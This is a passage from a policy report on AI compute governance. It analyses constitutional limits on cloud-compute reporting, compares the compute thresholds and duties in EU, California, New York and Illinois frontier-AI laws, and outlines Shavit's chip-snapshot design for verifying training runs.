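Even then, a customer has to overcome the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine to bank records in 1976 and to dialled telephone numbers in 1979. In the telephone case, it distinguished the numbers from the conversation, and lower courts have since treated internet addresses like dialled numbers. Lu expects them to treat records of compute the same way, because a cloud company needs those records to run its business. The encrypted contents would remain protected, like a phone conversation.

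The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) gives this distinction more support than any case Lu could cite. Police investigating a bank robbery had made Google identify phones that were near the bank at the time. *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (Kerr, 2026) supported the government and argued that obtaining the records was probably not a search of the suspect's papers. The majority held that it was a search, even though the suspect had switched on the tracking feature and the police looked at two hours of records at most. It compared the records to emails, documents and photographs, which people reasonably regard as their own even when stored on Google's servers. It distinguished the older cases on bank records and dialled numbers without overruling them.

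The decision does much more to help cloud customers keep their documents private than to help them hide their bills. The Supreme Court stressed that location records reveal intimate details of a person's life and that people can hardly avoid creating them. A company's invoice for 20,000 chips reveals nothing comparable about anyone. Officials can also still obtain protected material, since a search is generally lawful if a judge has issued a valid warrant based on probable cause. The Fourth Amendment is therefore a bigger obstacle to routinely inspecting every large customer's data than to investigating one suspect.

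Lu's argument does not distinguish between foreign and domestic customers, but the draft rule's training reports covered only foreign ones. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen with no voluntary ties to the United States when American agents searched his home in Mexico. It is less clear how much the amendment protects a foreign company's data on American servers. The privacy argument would be stronger against the reporting on domestic customers that Heim and colleagues wanted to add.

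### Consent through terms of service

A cloud company might try to avoid the dispute by asking customers to agree to searches in its terms of service. In 2020 a federal court in California held that a user of Microsoft's OneDrive storage service had consented to a search this way. But in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), an appeals court held that email customers could expect privacy even though the provider's terms gave it access to their accounts. In 2014 a New York court held that a clear statement that the company would actively help the police was enough for consent, but a passing reference to law enforcement was not.

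In their current terms, the three big cloud companies leave customers in control of their data, and none clearly says it will monitor content for law enforcement. Lu thinks such terms probably don't amount to consent. However, the companies could change them. Lu also notes that many users scroll past the terms without reading them. This casts doubt on an individual user's consent, but much less on that of an AI developer whose lawyers have negotiated a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

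### Compelled reports and compelled software

A law that forces people to say something normally faces strict scrutiny, which means the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Few laws meet this standard. Courts are more lenient when a business has to disclose facts about its services. Under the *Zauderer* test, named after a 1985 Supreme Court case, the disclosure must be purely factual, uncontroversial, not unduly burdensome, and reasonably related to a substantial government interest.

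Lu expects customers' names, payment details and compute records to pass this test. A court applying such a lenient test would probably defer to the government, even if cloud companies argued that reports are useless because a determined customer can split a training run between suppliers. A report on whether a model could help someone carry out attacks is less likely to pass. It would contain opinions as well as facts, because the cloud company would have to predict what the model could do and decide which uses counted as malicious. The company might also have to develop new ways to inspect encrypted data, a much heavier burden than copying figures from a bill.

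An order to build those inspection tools would also raise the question of whether forcing a company to write code is compelled speech. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) get into an iPhone used by a gunman. Apple asked the judge to cancel the order, and the two sides argued over the compelled speech question. The FBI then got into the phone another way, so no court decided it.

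Lu argues that cloud companies express a view about privacy when they design and promote encrypted services. An order to build a backdoor would make them contradict that view, so the government would have to satisfy strict scrutiny. A backdoor into every customer's account would fail that test, because only a fraction of the data could relate to a dangerous model. It might also be ineffective, since customers with something to hide could add their own encryption.

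This argument has less legal support than the one about searches. Lu relies on two decisions from around 2000 that treated encryption code as speech, but the court later withdrew the better-known one. Both cases also involved academics who wanted to share code, rather than companies required to write it. Other scholars argue that purely functional code has no First Amendment protection. Lu replies that the cloud companies' code is expressive as well as functional because it reflects their public commitments. If that were enough, a company could gain constitutional protection for almost any product design by advertising the values behind it. The draft rule also did not require anyone to build a backdoor.

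### Three requests to a cloud company

The practical effect of Lu's analysis depends on what the government asks for. For three possible requests, it leads to these results:

| Request | Fourth Amendment | First Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's name and chip-hours | Probably no protection, because these are ordinary business records | Probably lawful, because these are facts the company already collects |
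| Whether a job is a training run, and how large it is | Probably no protection if usage records provide the answer | Probably lawful if the company knows the answer |
| What the training data contain and what the model can do | Probably protected, especially if the customer used encryption | Open to serious challenge if the company must give opinions or build decryption tools |

The second request is not straightforward because a cloud company can't always tell training from inference, although Lu treats the time and size of a training run as plain facts. Sastry and colleagues point out that a cluster serving customers needs constant internet traffic, while a training cluster usually reads data stored locally. A cloud company could therefore judge which of the two a cluster is doing from the volume of traffic, without reading any of it, but it might be wrong.

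Asking the customer would be simpler. The cloud company could compare the answer with its billing records, as Brundage and colleagues suggested auditors do, and ask about any large amount of unexplained compute. It would have to report only the customer's answers and its own records.

Lu objects to the third request, which asks a cloud company to describe a model's abilities. The company can meet the other two with information it already has or can easily get, but to meet this one it would have to inspect the customer's work or guess.

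Lu acknowledges that this makes monitoring less useful, because the figures that are easiest to collect without invading privacy are not the ones most closely related to danger. These figures also don't show how careful a developer is, so a regulator that wants to know about safety tests has to ask the developer.

### Personal data, company secrets and state surveillance

Arguments about privacy in compute monitoring often lump together the interests of different people. A training set may contain medical or financial records about people who have never dealt with the cloud company or the developer. Those people have a strong interest in keeping officials from seeing the data, but a report of chip-hours reveals nothing about them.

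The amount of compute a developer uses may itself be a secret. A rule limited to usage figures would address most of Lu's objections but would not protect that secret.

State surveillance is a broader concern, because officials may collect information for one purpose and use it for another. Demand for cloud data is already large. Lieberfeld and Richards (2023) report that Google received more than 97,000 requests from US law enforcement in 2021. Sastry and colleagues ask how corrupt or oppressive officials might misuse a register of chips, and they warn that crude methods of inspecting computing jobs could be disastrous for human rights.

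By this standard, the identity checks were the most worrying part of the draft rule, because they would have put the personal details of very many ordinary people on file. Supporters of compute monitoring could have dropped these checks and kept the much narrower training reports.

### Safeguards for monitoring

Lu recommends limiting what information officials can request and which organisations must provide it. Sastry and colleagues would similarly confine controls to chips made for AI supercomputers and leave out consumer hardware as far as possible, so that a regulator would have no reason to monitor someone's gaming computer. They would also add legal safeguards to every control. They would regularly review which technologies each control covers, because a fixed compute threshold reaches more people as chips get cheaper.

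Technology could further reduce the information disclosed. In nuclear arms control, inspectors can use an "information barrier" to confirm that a warhead has the properties its owner claims without learning how it works. Researchers hope to build something similar for compute. A chip might keep a cryptographic record of how much computation it did and where. The developer could show this record to a regulator without revealing the data or the code. Lu thinks courts would look more favourably on such a scheme because cloud companies would not have to inspect their customers' work.

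*Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) suggests that software built into the chips should collect only a few critical pieces of information, such as whether a training run has passed a compute threshold and snapshots of the model's weights. The snapshots would reveal far more than the threshold check, which needs only a yes or a no. A snapshot of the weights is a copy of the model, which is what a developer most wants to protect from theft.

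No technical design settles who should do the checking. Bernabei and colleagues ask why anyone should trust the verifiers and how the verifiers would keep the information secure. Monitoring only the few largest developers reduces these problems but doesn't remove them, because information about those developers would still be very attractive to spies.

Companies can also protect data by making themselves unable to hand it over. In July 2025 Google moved the kind of location records at issue in *Chatrie* from its own servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer supply them to the police. Confidential computing has much the same effect on a cloud customer's data. A monitoring scheme that needs only usage records could still work, but one that depends on reading customers' data would be able to read less of it as more customers adopted the technology.

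### When a developer reports on itself

Most of the Fourth Amendment argument does not apply when a developer owns its data centres, because the government asks the developer directly for its own figures. No cloud company becomes a government agent or has to break a promise to a customer, and no third party holds the developer's records. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring companies to file reports on their compliance with the law, and held that corporations have a weaker right to privacy than individuals. Lu's concerns would apply if the government demanded the private messages that customers send to a developer's models, but the total compute used for inference does not reveal those messages.

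The developer could still object to compelled speech. A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI challenging California's Assembly Bill 2013 is an early test. The law requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training datasets, according to the ruling quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued, and xAI appealed.

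California's victory may not last. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that Bernal chose a stricter test than the *Zauderer* test Lu relies on, because the Supreme Court has used *Zauderer* only for misleading advertising. Under the stricter test, a law must not demand more than is necessary for its purpose. Bernal found it too early to decide whether California's law does, and he warned that xAI might eventually win. If other courts use the same test, even factual reports on compute will need a more careful justification than Lu expected.

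Bernal also treated the summaries as commercial speech because they could help the public compare AI models. A confidential report to the Department of Commerce would not help the public do this. The government would probably have to rely on national security to defend a rule like the September 2024 one, and Lu thinks courts would accept that as a substantial interest.

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise lawmakers to ask developers for facts rather than judgements. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court now handling xAI's case, upheld a rule that made shops tell customers about federal guidelines on radiation from mobile phones. The court later blocked a law that required online businesses to give opinions on the risk that children would see harmful content. By this reasoning, lawmakers could relatively safely ask a developer for its total compute and a list of the tests it has run. An order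 to state whether its model is dangerous would be easier to challenge.

Large developers may also choose to cooperate. In 2024, Bernabei and colleagues expected some resistance to monitoring built into chips, but noted that the leading AI companies had accepted voluntary safety commitments and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress for an international agency to verify the use of compute. Less than two years later, xAI went to court over a general summary of its training data, which is a smaller demand than regular reports on how it uses its chips.

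## Who is covered: compute thresholds in European and US state law

The federal drafts would have collected information about large training runs without setting safety standards for the companies behind them. The European Union and three US states went further. Their laws use training compute to identify the developers of the most advanced models, then require those developers to assess dangers, plan for them and report serious incidents. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 10^26 operations, as Biden's order had, and the EU set it at 10^25.

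### The four laws

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross this threshold. It must then test the model, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its abilities or number of users.

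In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which relied more on legal liability than the state's eventual law, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology industry association CCIA, Newsom thought the bill too broad and not properly based on risk. In his veto message, he also warned that small, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill targeted. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, found that state legislators then put less emphasis on liability and more on transparency. Newsom signed the resulting bill, SB 53, in September 2025.

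SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines two groups of companies. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers.

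New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act uses California's thresholds and most of its definitions. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, and became the first state to require a yearly outside audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

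| | EU AI Act | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test for the full duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | No | From 2028 |
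| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Start date | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

### Duties and penalties in the states

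A large frontier developer in California must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it tests its models for catastrophic risk, decides whether to release them, protects unreleased weights from theft and controls its own use of the models. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model escaping human control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

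The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model. Every three months it must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from models it uses internally, so the law also covers models that are not yet on sale.

Each company writes its own framework. It breaks the law if it fails to publish the framework, misleads people about it or doesn't follow it. The state can fine a company for breaking its promises, but the law sets no minimum safety standard for them. A developer that promises little therefore runs less legal risk than one that promises a lot. Publication counteracts this incentive to promise little, because customers, journalists and rival companies can read the framework and compare it with others. The federal drafts would have kept the equivalent information secret.

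The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Senate passed, adds an audit of large developers. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can read unredacted documents and judges whether the developer has complied with the law and how good its internal controls are, so a developer that faithfully followed a weak framework could still pass. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

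The fines are small relative to developers' revenue. California's maximum of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that could face it. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the European maximum would be $300 million, or 3%. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, while the three state laws rely on civil penalties.

A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue has lighter duties. It must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses, report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It may not punish safety staff who report dangers. But in all three states, the fines for breaking these rules apply only to large developers. California's attorney general, for example, can't use SB 53 to fine a small developer for hiding an accident, though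 an employee there can sue over retaliation whatever the company's size.

### Which models and companies exceed the thresholds

By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP, the first of them GPT-4. Far fewer exceed the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, puts the number at a handful and gives projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. One of the earliest was xAI's Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimates took several times 10^26 FLOP to train. Developers seldom publish their training compute, so most of these figures are outside estimates and the true count could be higher.

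The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI as subject to the Illinois law. Some models fall between the European and American thresholds. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, nearly four times the European threshold but well under half the American one.

Llama's weights are open, meaning anyone can download them. None of the three states exempts open-weight models, and their definition of deploying a model includes letting others copy or modify it. The EU excuses open-source developers from some paperwork unless their model poses systemic risk.

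The revenue test usually exempts start-ups from the heaviest duties, although revenue is a poor measure of what a company can build. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. If such a company trained a model with 10^27 FLOP, it would not have to publish a safety framework in any of the three states. The EU has no revenue test, so the company would have the full European duties if it put the model on the market there.

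Universities can have high revenue but use little compute. New York exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research, as well as Empire AI, a research computing consortium. California has no such exemption, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Stanford takes in far more than $500 million a year, so it would count as a large developer there if it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. For now it falls below that threshold, because no university is likely to spend what such a training run would cost.

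New York's law applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, so foreign companies have the same duties as American ones. Collecting a fine from a foreign company with no American office would be harder, especially if it had only posted its model's weights online.

These rules mostly do not cover governments. New York and Illinois define a developer as a nongovernmental person or organisation. All three states exclude lawful activity of the federal government from their definition of catastrophic risk, and the EU Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes. These laws would not require anyone to publish a plan for a model trained by a defence ministry, even though it could be as dangerous as a commercial one.

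### Who checks the amount of compute

The state laws use compute as a trigger, but they don't require anyone to report it. When a Californian developer releases a new model, it must publish the languages the model supports, among other things, but not the FLOP used to train it. The developer calculates its own compute and decides whether the law applies. New York and Illinois will require large developers to register and name their main owners, and officials there can ask for other information, which could include a compute total.

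California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, with its first recommendations due by January 1, 2027. The law directs the department to prefer definitions that outsiders can verify. Outsiders currently have to start from public clues, such as the number of parameters or the size of the developer's data centres. This limitation matters little for a company that already admits to being at the frontier, but it would matter if a company trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and claimed to have used 9 × 10^25, which is below the 10^26 threshold.

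The EU collects more information. Besides notifying the Commission, developers must keep technical documents that state how much compute they used for training, and the Commission can demand to see them. The EU Act is the only one of the four laws that comes close to compute monitoring, although it covers individual models rather than all of a company's chip use.

### A company that fine-tunes another's model

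Suppose one company trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and a start-up fine-tunes it with another 10^24. The state laws add the two amounts, so the start-up's version is a frontier model. This closes a gap in the federal draft, which referred to single training runs. But California and New York count a company as a frontier developer only if it used more than 10^26 FLOP itself, so the start-up, which used a hundredth of that, has no duties.

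The EU reaches the same result by a different rule. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model using more than a third of the original's training compute counts as a new provider, with duties of its own. In this case the limit would be 5 × 10^25 operations. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have set a fixed limit of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning, according to Pistillo and colleagues' *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025).

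These rules don't apply to thousands of businesses that adapt models for ordinary purposes, but they also miss some of the most worrying modifications. For example, removing Llama 2 Chat's safety training took far less compute than any of the thresholds.

The result is different if the two companies contribute equally. Suppose the first uses 6 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and the second downloads them and trains for another 6 × 10^25. The final model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so it is a frontier model under Californian law. But neither company used 10^26 operations itself, so on a literal reading the model has no frontier developer and nobody owes any duties. New York's definition of a person includes a group "acting in concert", which would cover two companies that planned the split but not two that acted independently. The Illinois wording is looser, and a court might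 count the first company's compute toward the second company's total. In the EU, both companies would be over the threshold.

### A cloud company that trains nothing

A company such as CoreWeave, whose main business is renting out AI chips, could own 100,000 of them without training a model. As calculated earlier, a cluster of that size can complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. Biden's order would have required the company to report the cluster. None of the four laws requires this, because they place their duties on developers.

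Leaving cloud companies out of these state laws is reasonable if the aim is to make someone write a safety plan, since a cloud company has no model to plan for, but it is a weakness if the aim is to find out who is training models. Cloud companies have billing records that could confirm or contradict a developer's compute calculation, and no state official will receive those records under these laws. SB 1047 would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model, but SB 53 has no similar requirement.

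### A small model that thinks for a long time

Inference is a harder problem because developers can make up for some of a small model's missing training by spending more compute on each answer. The model can often solve a difficult task by writing out long chains of reasoning, or by making many attempts and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in one that uses inference heavily. None of the thresholds it reviews takes account of inference.

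Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give real examples. With a technique that repeatedly combines a model's own attempts, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with four billion parameters performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini, a larger reasoning model. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, so the standard formula gives:

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^9) × (3.6 × 10^13) = 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP

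That is less than a tenth of the European threshold and less than a hundredth of the American one.

Monitoring large clusters wouldn't reveal this kind of use either. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 8 × 10^9 for this model. A hundred attempts at a problem, each 20,000 tokens long, would need:

100 × 20,000 × 8 × 10^9 = 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP

One H100 at half its peak speed could do that in about half a minute.

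Heavy inference helped a small model catch up with o3-mini, which OpenAI released in early 2025. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable, and heavy inference hasn't been shown to bring a model of that size to their level. Goemans and colleagues say that inference can replace training only "within limits".

### Whether training compute is a fair proxy for risk

The case for the thresholds begins with the link between compute and ability. As developers use more compute, together with more data and parameters, a model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly and predictably. Its practical abilities also improve, but less evenly. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic before the score jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A compute total can therefore indicate that a model is likely to be among the most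 capable, but not which dangerous things it can do.

For that reason, Pistillo and colleagues want governments to use the threshold as a filter. Models above it would get closer scrutiny, including tests of what they can do, and the results would determine any further measures. Heim and Koessler took the same position in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They considered compute the best available measure for an initial selection but opposed using it alone to decide what precautions a developer should take.

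Any fixed threshold will become outdated in two ways. First, training runs grow, so models that are no longer near the frontier cross the threshold. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, which amounts to a tenfold increase in about a year and a half. Second, algorithms improve, contributing as much every nine months as a doubling of compute. At that rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls to a tenth in about 3.3 doublings, or 30 months. An ability that first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could therefore appear two and a half years later in one trained with 10^25, which no American state would cover.

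Raising the threshold fixes the first problem and worsens the second. It suits a law meant to give early notice of new dangers, but a law meant to control a known danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, needs a threshold that falls as algorithms improve. Eventually that falling threshold would cover so many developers that a test of the ability itself would be more practical. When it passed SB 53, the Californian legislature noted that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that this may require further legislation.

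The computer scientist Sara Hooker's objection is more basic. In Ansari's summary, she argues that thresholds are shortsighted because the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and more compute doesn't always mean more risk. Training compute also doesn't reflect how people use a model after training. Ansari lists four ways to stay below a threshold, taken from work by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute for inference. Some of these work only if the law doesn't count the earlier training. The state laws and the EU count at least some of it, but developers can still stay below both sets of thresholds by using more compute for inference.

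Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind and the others at the Centre for the Governance of AI, extend the objection to improvements that come from outside the model, such as surrounding software and specialised data. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. They also cite research in which specialised datasets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would, making a model trained with 10^23 FLOP perform like one trained with 10^26 on the relevant task. Secret government data on pathogens or software flaws might have similar effects, and the original developer would have no way to test for them.

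Yet the evidence from Goemans and colleagues also supports a compute threshold. They note that extra inference did little for earlier, weaker models, and that complex software built around a model adds most when the model is very capable. If so, the most dangerous combinations will often include a model from one of the largest developers, which these laws cover. Goemans and colleagues would keep rules for models and add rules for the company as a whole, the software built around models, AI agents and cloud services. Ansari observes that checking how customers use inference would be harder than checking training, because a cloud company would face huge numbers of small automated requests instead of a few long jobs. It would also intrude much more on users' privacy.

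The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Supporters of thresholds accept that compute is an imperfect proxy, and Ansari keeps it as a first screening. The practical dispute is about models below the threshold. The EU can designate one that looks dangerous, but the three states have no equivalent power, so under their laws the threshold settles whether a model is covered. The choice of number therefore matters more in those states than Heim and Koessler thought it should.

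### Smaller companies and Anthropic's draft bill

Technology companies have repeatedly said that such laws will hurt small businesses. PYMNTS reported that IBM and Meta called an earlier version of New York's bill unworkable for small developers. Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who sponsored it, replied that it would apply only to companies spending at least $100 million on training. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued that state AI laws impose costs across the country that far outweigh their local benefits.

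The final state laws address much of this. A company below 10^26 operations has no duties under them, and one below $500 million in revenue has only the light ones. Complying with different rules in several states could still be expensive, and Levi and colleagues describe an emerging "patchwork". *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, finds the three laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice. The second description is more accurate about who has to comply, because the thresholds are identical. The laws differ in deadlines, registration and audits, and these differences mostly affect companies that can afford lawyers.

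A lower threshold would cover more developers. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, asked on X whether that was still the frontier. He thought some of the ideas were reasonable for true frontier companies, but wrote that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups.

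The cost of a training run makes this plausible. An H100 at half its peak speed performs about 4.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million GPU-hours. At $3 per GPU-hour, the run costs about $17 million. Many venture-backed start-ups could pay that, but few could pay the $170 million needed for 10^26 FLOP. "Most of Silicon Valley" is still an exaggeration, because most software companies use or adapt other companies' models and never train a large one. "Eventually" is the stronger part of the argument, because a fixed threshold covers more companies each year as chips get cheaper.

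A lower threshold needn't burden start-ups if the law also has a revenue test. With the states' $500 million limit, a bill could cover larger companies' models from 10^25 upwards and exempt most young companies. It would also exempt a well-funded laboratory with no product, unless lawmakers counted investment or compute spending as well as sales. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists Anthropic as a supporter of SB 53, which uses the higher threshold.

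The burden also depends on what the law requires. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Politico's account of the draft, under which independent evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would periodically examine a developer and its frontier models. The developer could pay the evaluators, who would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. For a company that had spent $17 million on training, repeated outside evaluations could be a serious expense. Reporting its compute would cost it very little, so a law could use a low threshold for reporting and a higher one for evaluations.

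Anthropic's spokesperson confirmed the draft and called its contents "sensible policies", but most of the public argument that followed was about another part of it, the limits on when the government could block a model. The government could have done so only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found the draft stronger than a rival federal bill in some ways and weaker in others, and doubted that it was better than nothing given the state laws it would replace.

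Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to another critic, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin. Amodei defended the company's record, including its support for SB 53, and by Mowshowitz's account conceded that the company could have handled the draft better. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company would rewrite part of the bill in response to the safety advocates. They had complained that it gave the government too little power over the largest developers, while Sacks had objected that it covered too many small ones. Congress could satisfy both with a higher threshold and stronger powers above it, but any regulation of models below the threshold would then have to come from other laws.

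## Checking training runs from chip records: the Shavit design

The EU and the three states rely on developers to calculate their own training compute, as Biden's order did. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to check these figures. Shavit (2023) designed one in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a large language model from 2022. The design lets an inspector check a developer's figures without having to trust the developer or see its model.

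The AI chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training, and the developer keeps a detailed record of each training run. An inspector examines a random sample of chips, then repeats parts of the recorded training to see whether it produces the saved copies. A register of chip owners shows whether the developer has left any chips out.

Shavit assumes a developer that would gain from breaking a rule but will break it only if it can still appear to comply. The developer might be a company under domestic law or a government under a treaty, with skilled hackers to help it. The paper presents a high-level design that depends on solving several open problems, and nobody has built the whole system.

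### Snapshots of the weights

A large model's weights don't fit in one chip's memory, so developers divide them among many chips. Each chip holds millions or billions of weights and updates them after every training step. Its memory therefore always contains a piece of the unfinished model, and the exact numbers in that piece depend on all the training so far.

Shavit would change the chips' firmware, the built-in software that controls them, so that each chip pauses at random moments and saves a snapshot of its piece of the model. The timing is random because a developer that knew it in advance could load false weights just before each snapshot. In the paper's calculations, each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. The chip must also refuse firmware that its manufacturer has not approved, or the developer could install a version that saves nothing. Nvidia has already used firmware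 to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its GPUs.

The developer stores the full copy of the weights, and the inspector gets only a hash of it. If the developer later produces the copy, the inspector can recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody has altered the weights. Nobody can recover the weights from the hash, so a leaked hash would not reveal the model. The snapshots that Bernabei and colleagues suggested collecting would not have this protection.

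### Recomputing part of the record

The developer has to account for each snapshot with a "training transcript". This contains the code and settings, the training data in the order the model received it, and full copies of the model at regular intervals, called checkpoints. At first the developer hands over only hashes of these, which commit it to one version of the transcript without revealing the contents.

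Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so the inspector repeats a few short stretches. Suppose the transcript contains two checkpoints, W₁ and W₂, a thousand steps apart. Starting from W₁, the inspector trains for a thousand steps on the recorded data and gets a result, W₂′. The stretch passes if this result is close enough to the recorded one:

‖W₂ − W₂′‖ < ε

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights, and ε is a small tolerance. Some tolerance is necessary even when the record is accurate, because chips round their results and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers.

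The developer loads the real data and weights onto a cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The cluster checks the data and weights against the hashes, repeats the training and reports only a pass or a fail. The inspector can also use the cluster to test the finished model.

Checking the transcript is the least secure part of the design, because nobody has proved that a developer can't forge one. A forger knows the true transcript and may be willing to use more compute on the forgery than the original run took. Researchers have already fooled an earlier method of this kind, which was meant to show who had trained a model. Shavit suggests making developers commit to their data and settings before training starts, when they can't know what the snapshots will contain. But leading developers now make heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model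 learns from the results of its own attempts. Committing to the data in advance is hard in that case, because much of it doesn't exist until training is under way.

### How many chips to inspect

The inspector checks a chip's serial number, reads its stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering. The serial number shows that this is the chip the inspector asked for and that the developer hasn't secretly sold it. A developer that doesn't want inspectors in its data centre can send the chips to a neutral site.

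If a share p of the records belongs to a forbidden run, an inspector who checks k records at random will find at least one of them with probability:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Each check misses the run with probability 1 − p, so k checks all miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. If the share p is 1%, 300 checks all miss the run with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of catching it. For the same chance, the inspector needs 29 checks if p is 10% and about 3,000 if p is 0.1%.

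The formula assumes that the inspector chooses at random from a complete list and that the developer can't predict the choice. It also assumes that the inspector recognises any forbidden record they see. This requires that chips log accurately or show signs of tampering, and that false transcripts fail the recomputation. If false transcripts passed half the time, the effective share would be half as large.

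Shavit calculates p from the size of the run:

p = H ÷ (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × M))

Here H is the run's compute in FLOP, a is the number of FLOP one chip performs in a day, T is the run's length in days, and C is the number of chips the company owns. The fraction is the share of those chips that the run needs. The bracket is the probability that a chip saves at least one snapshot between inspections, if it saves f snapshots a day on average and inspections are M days apart.

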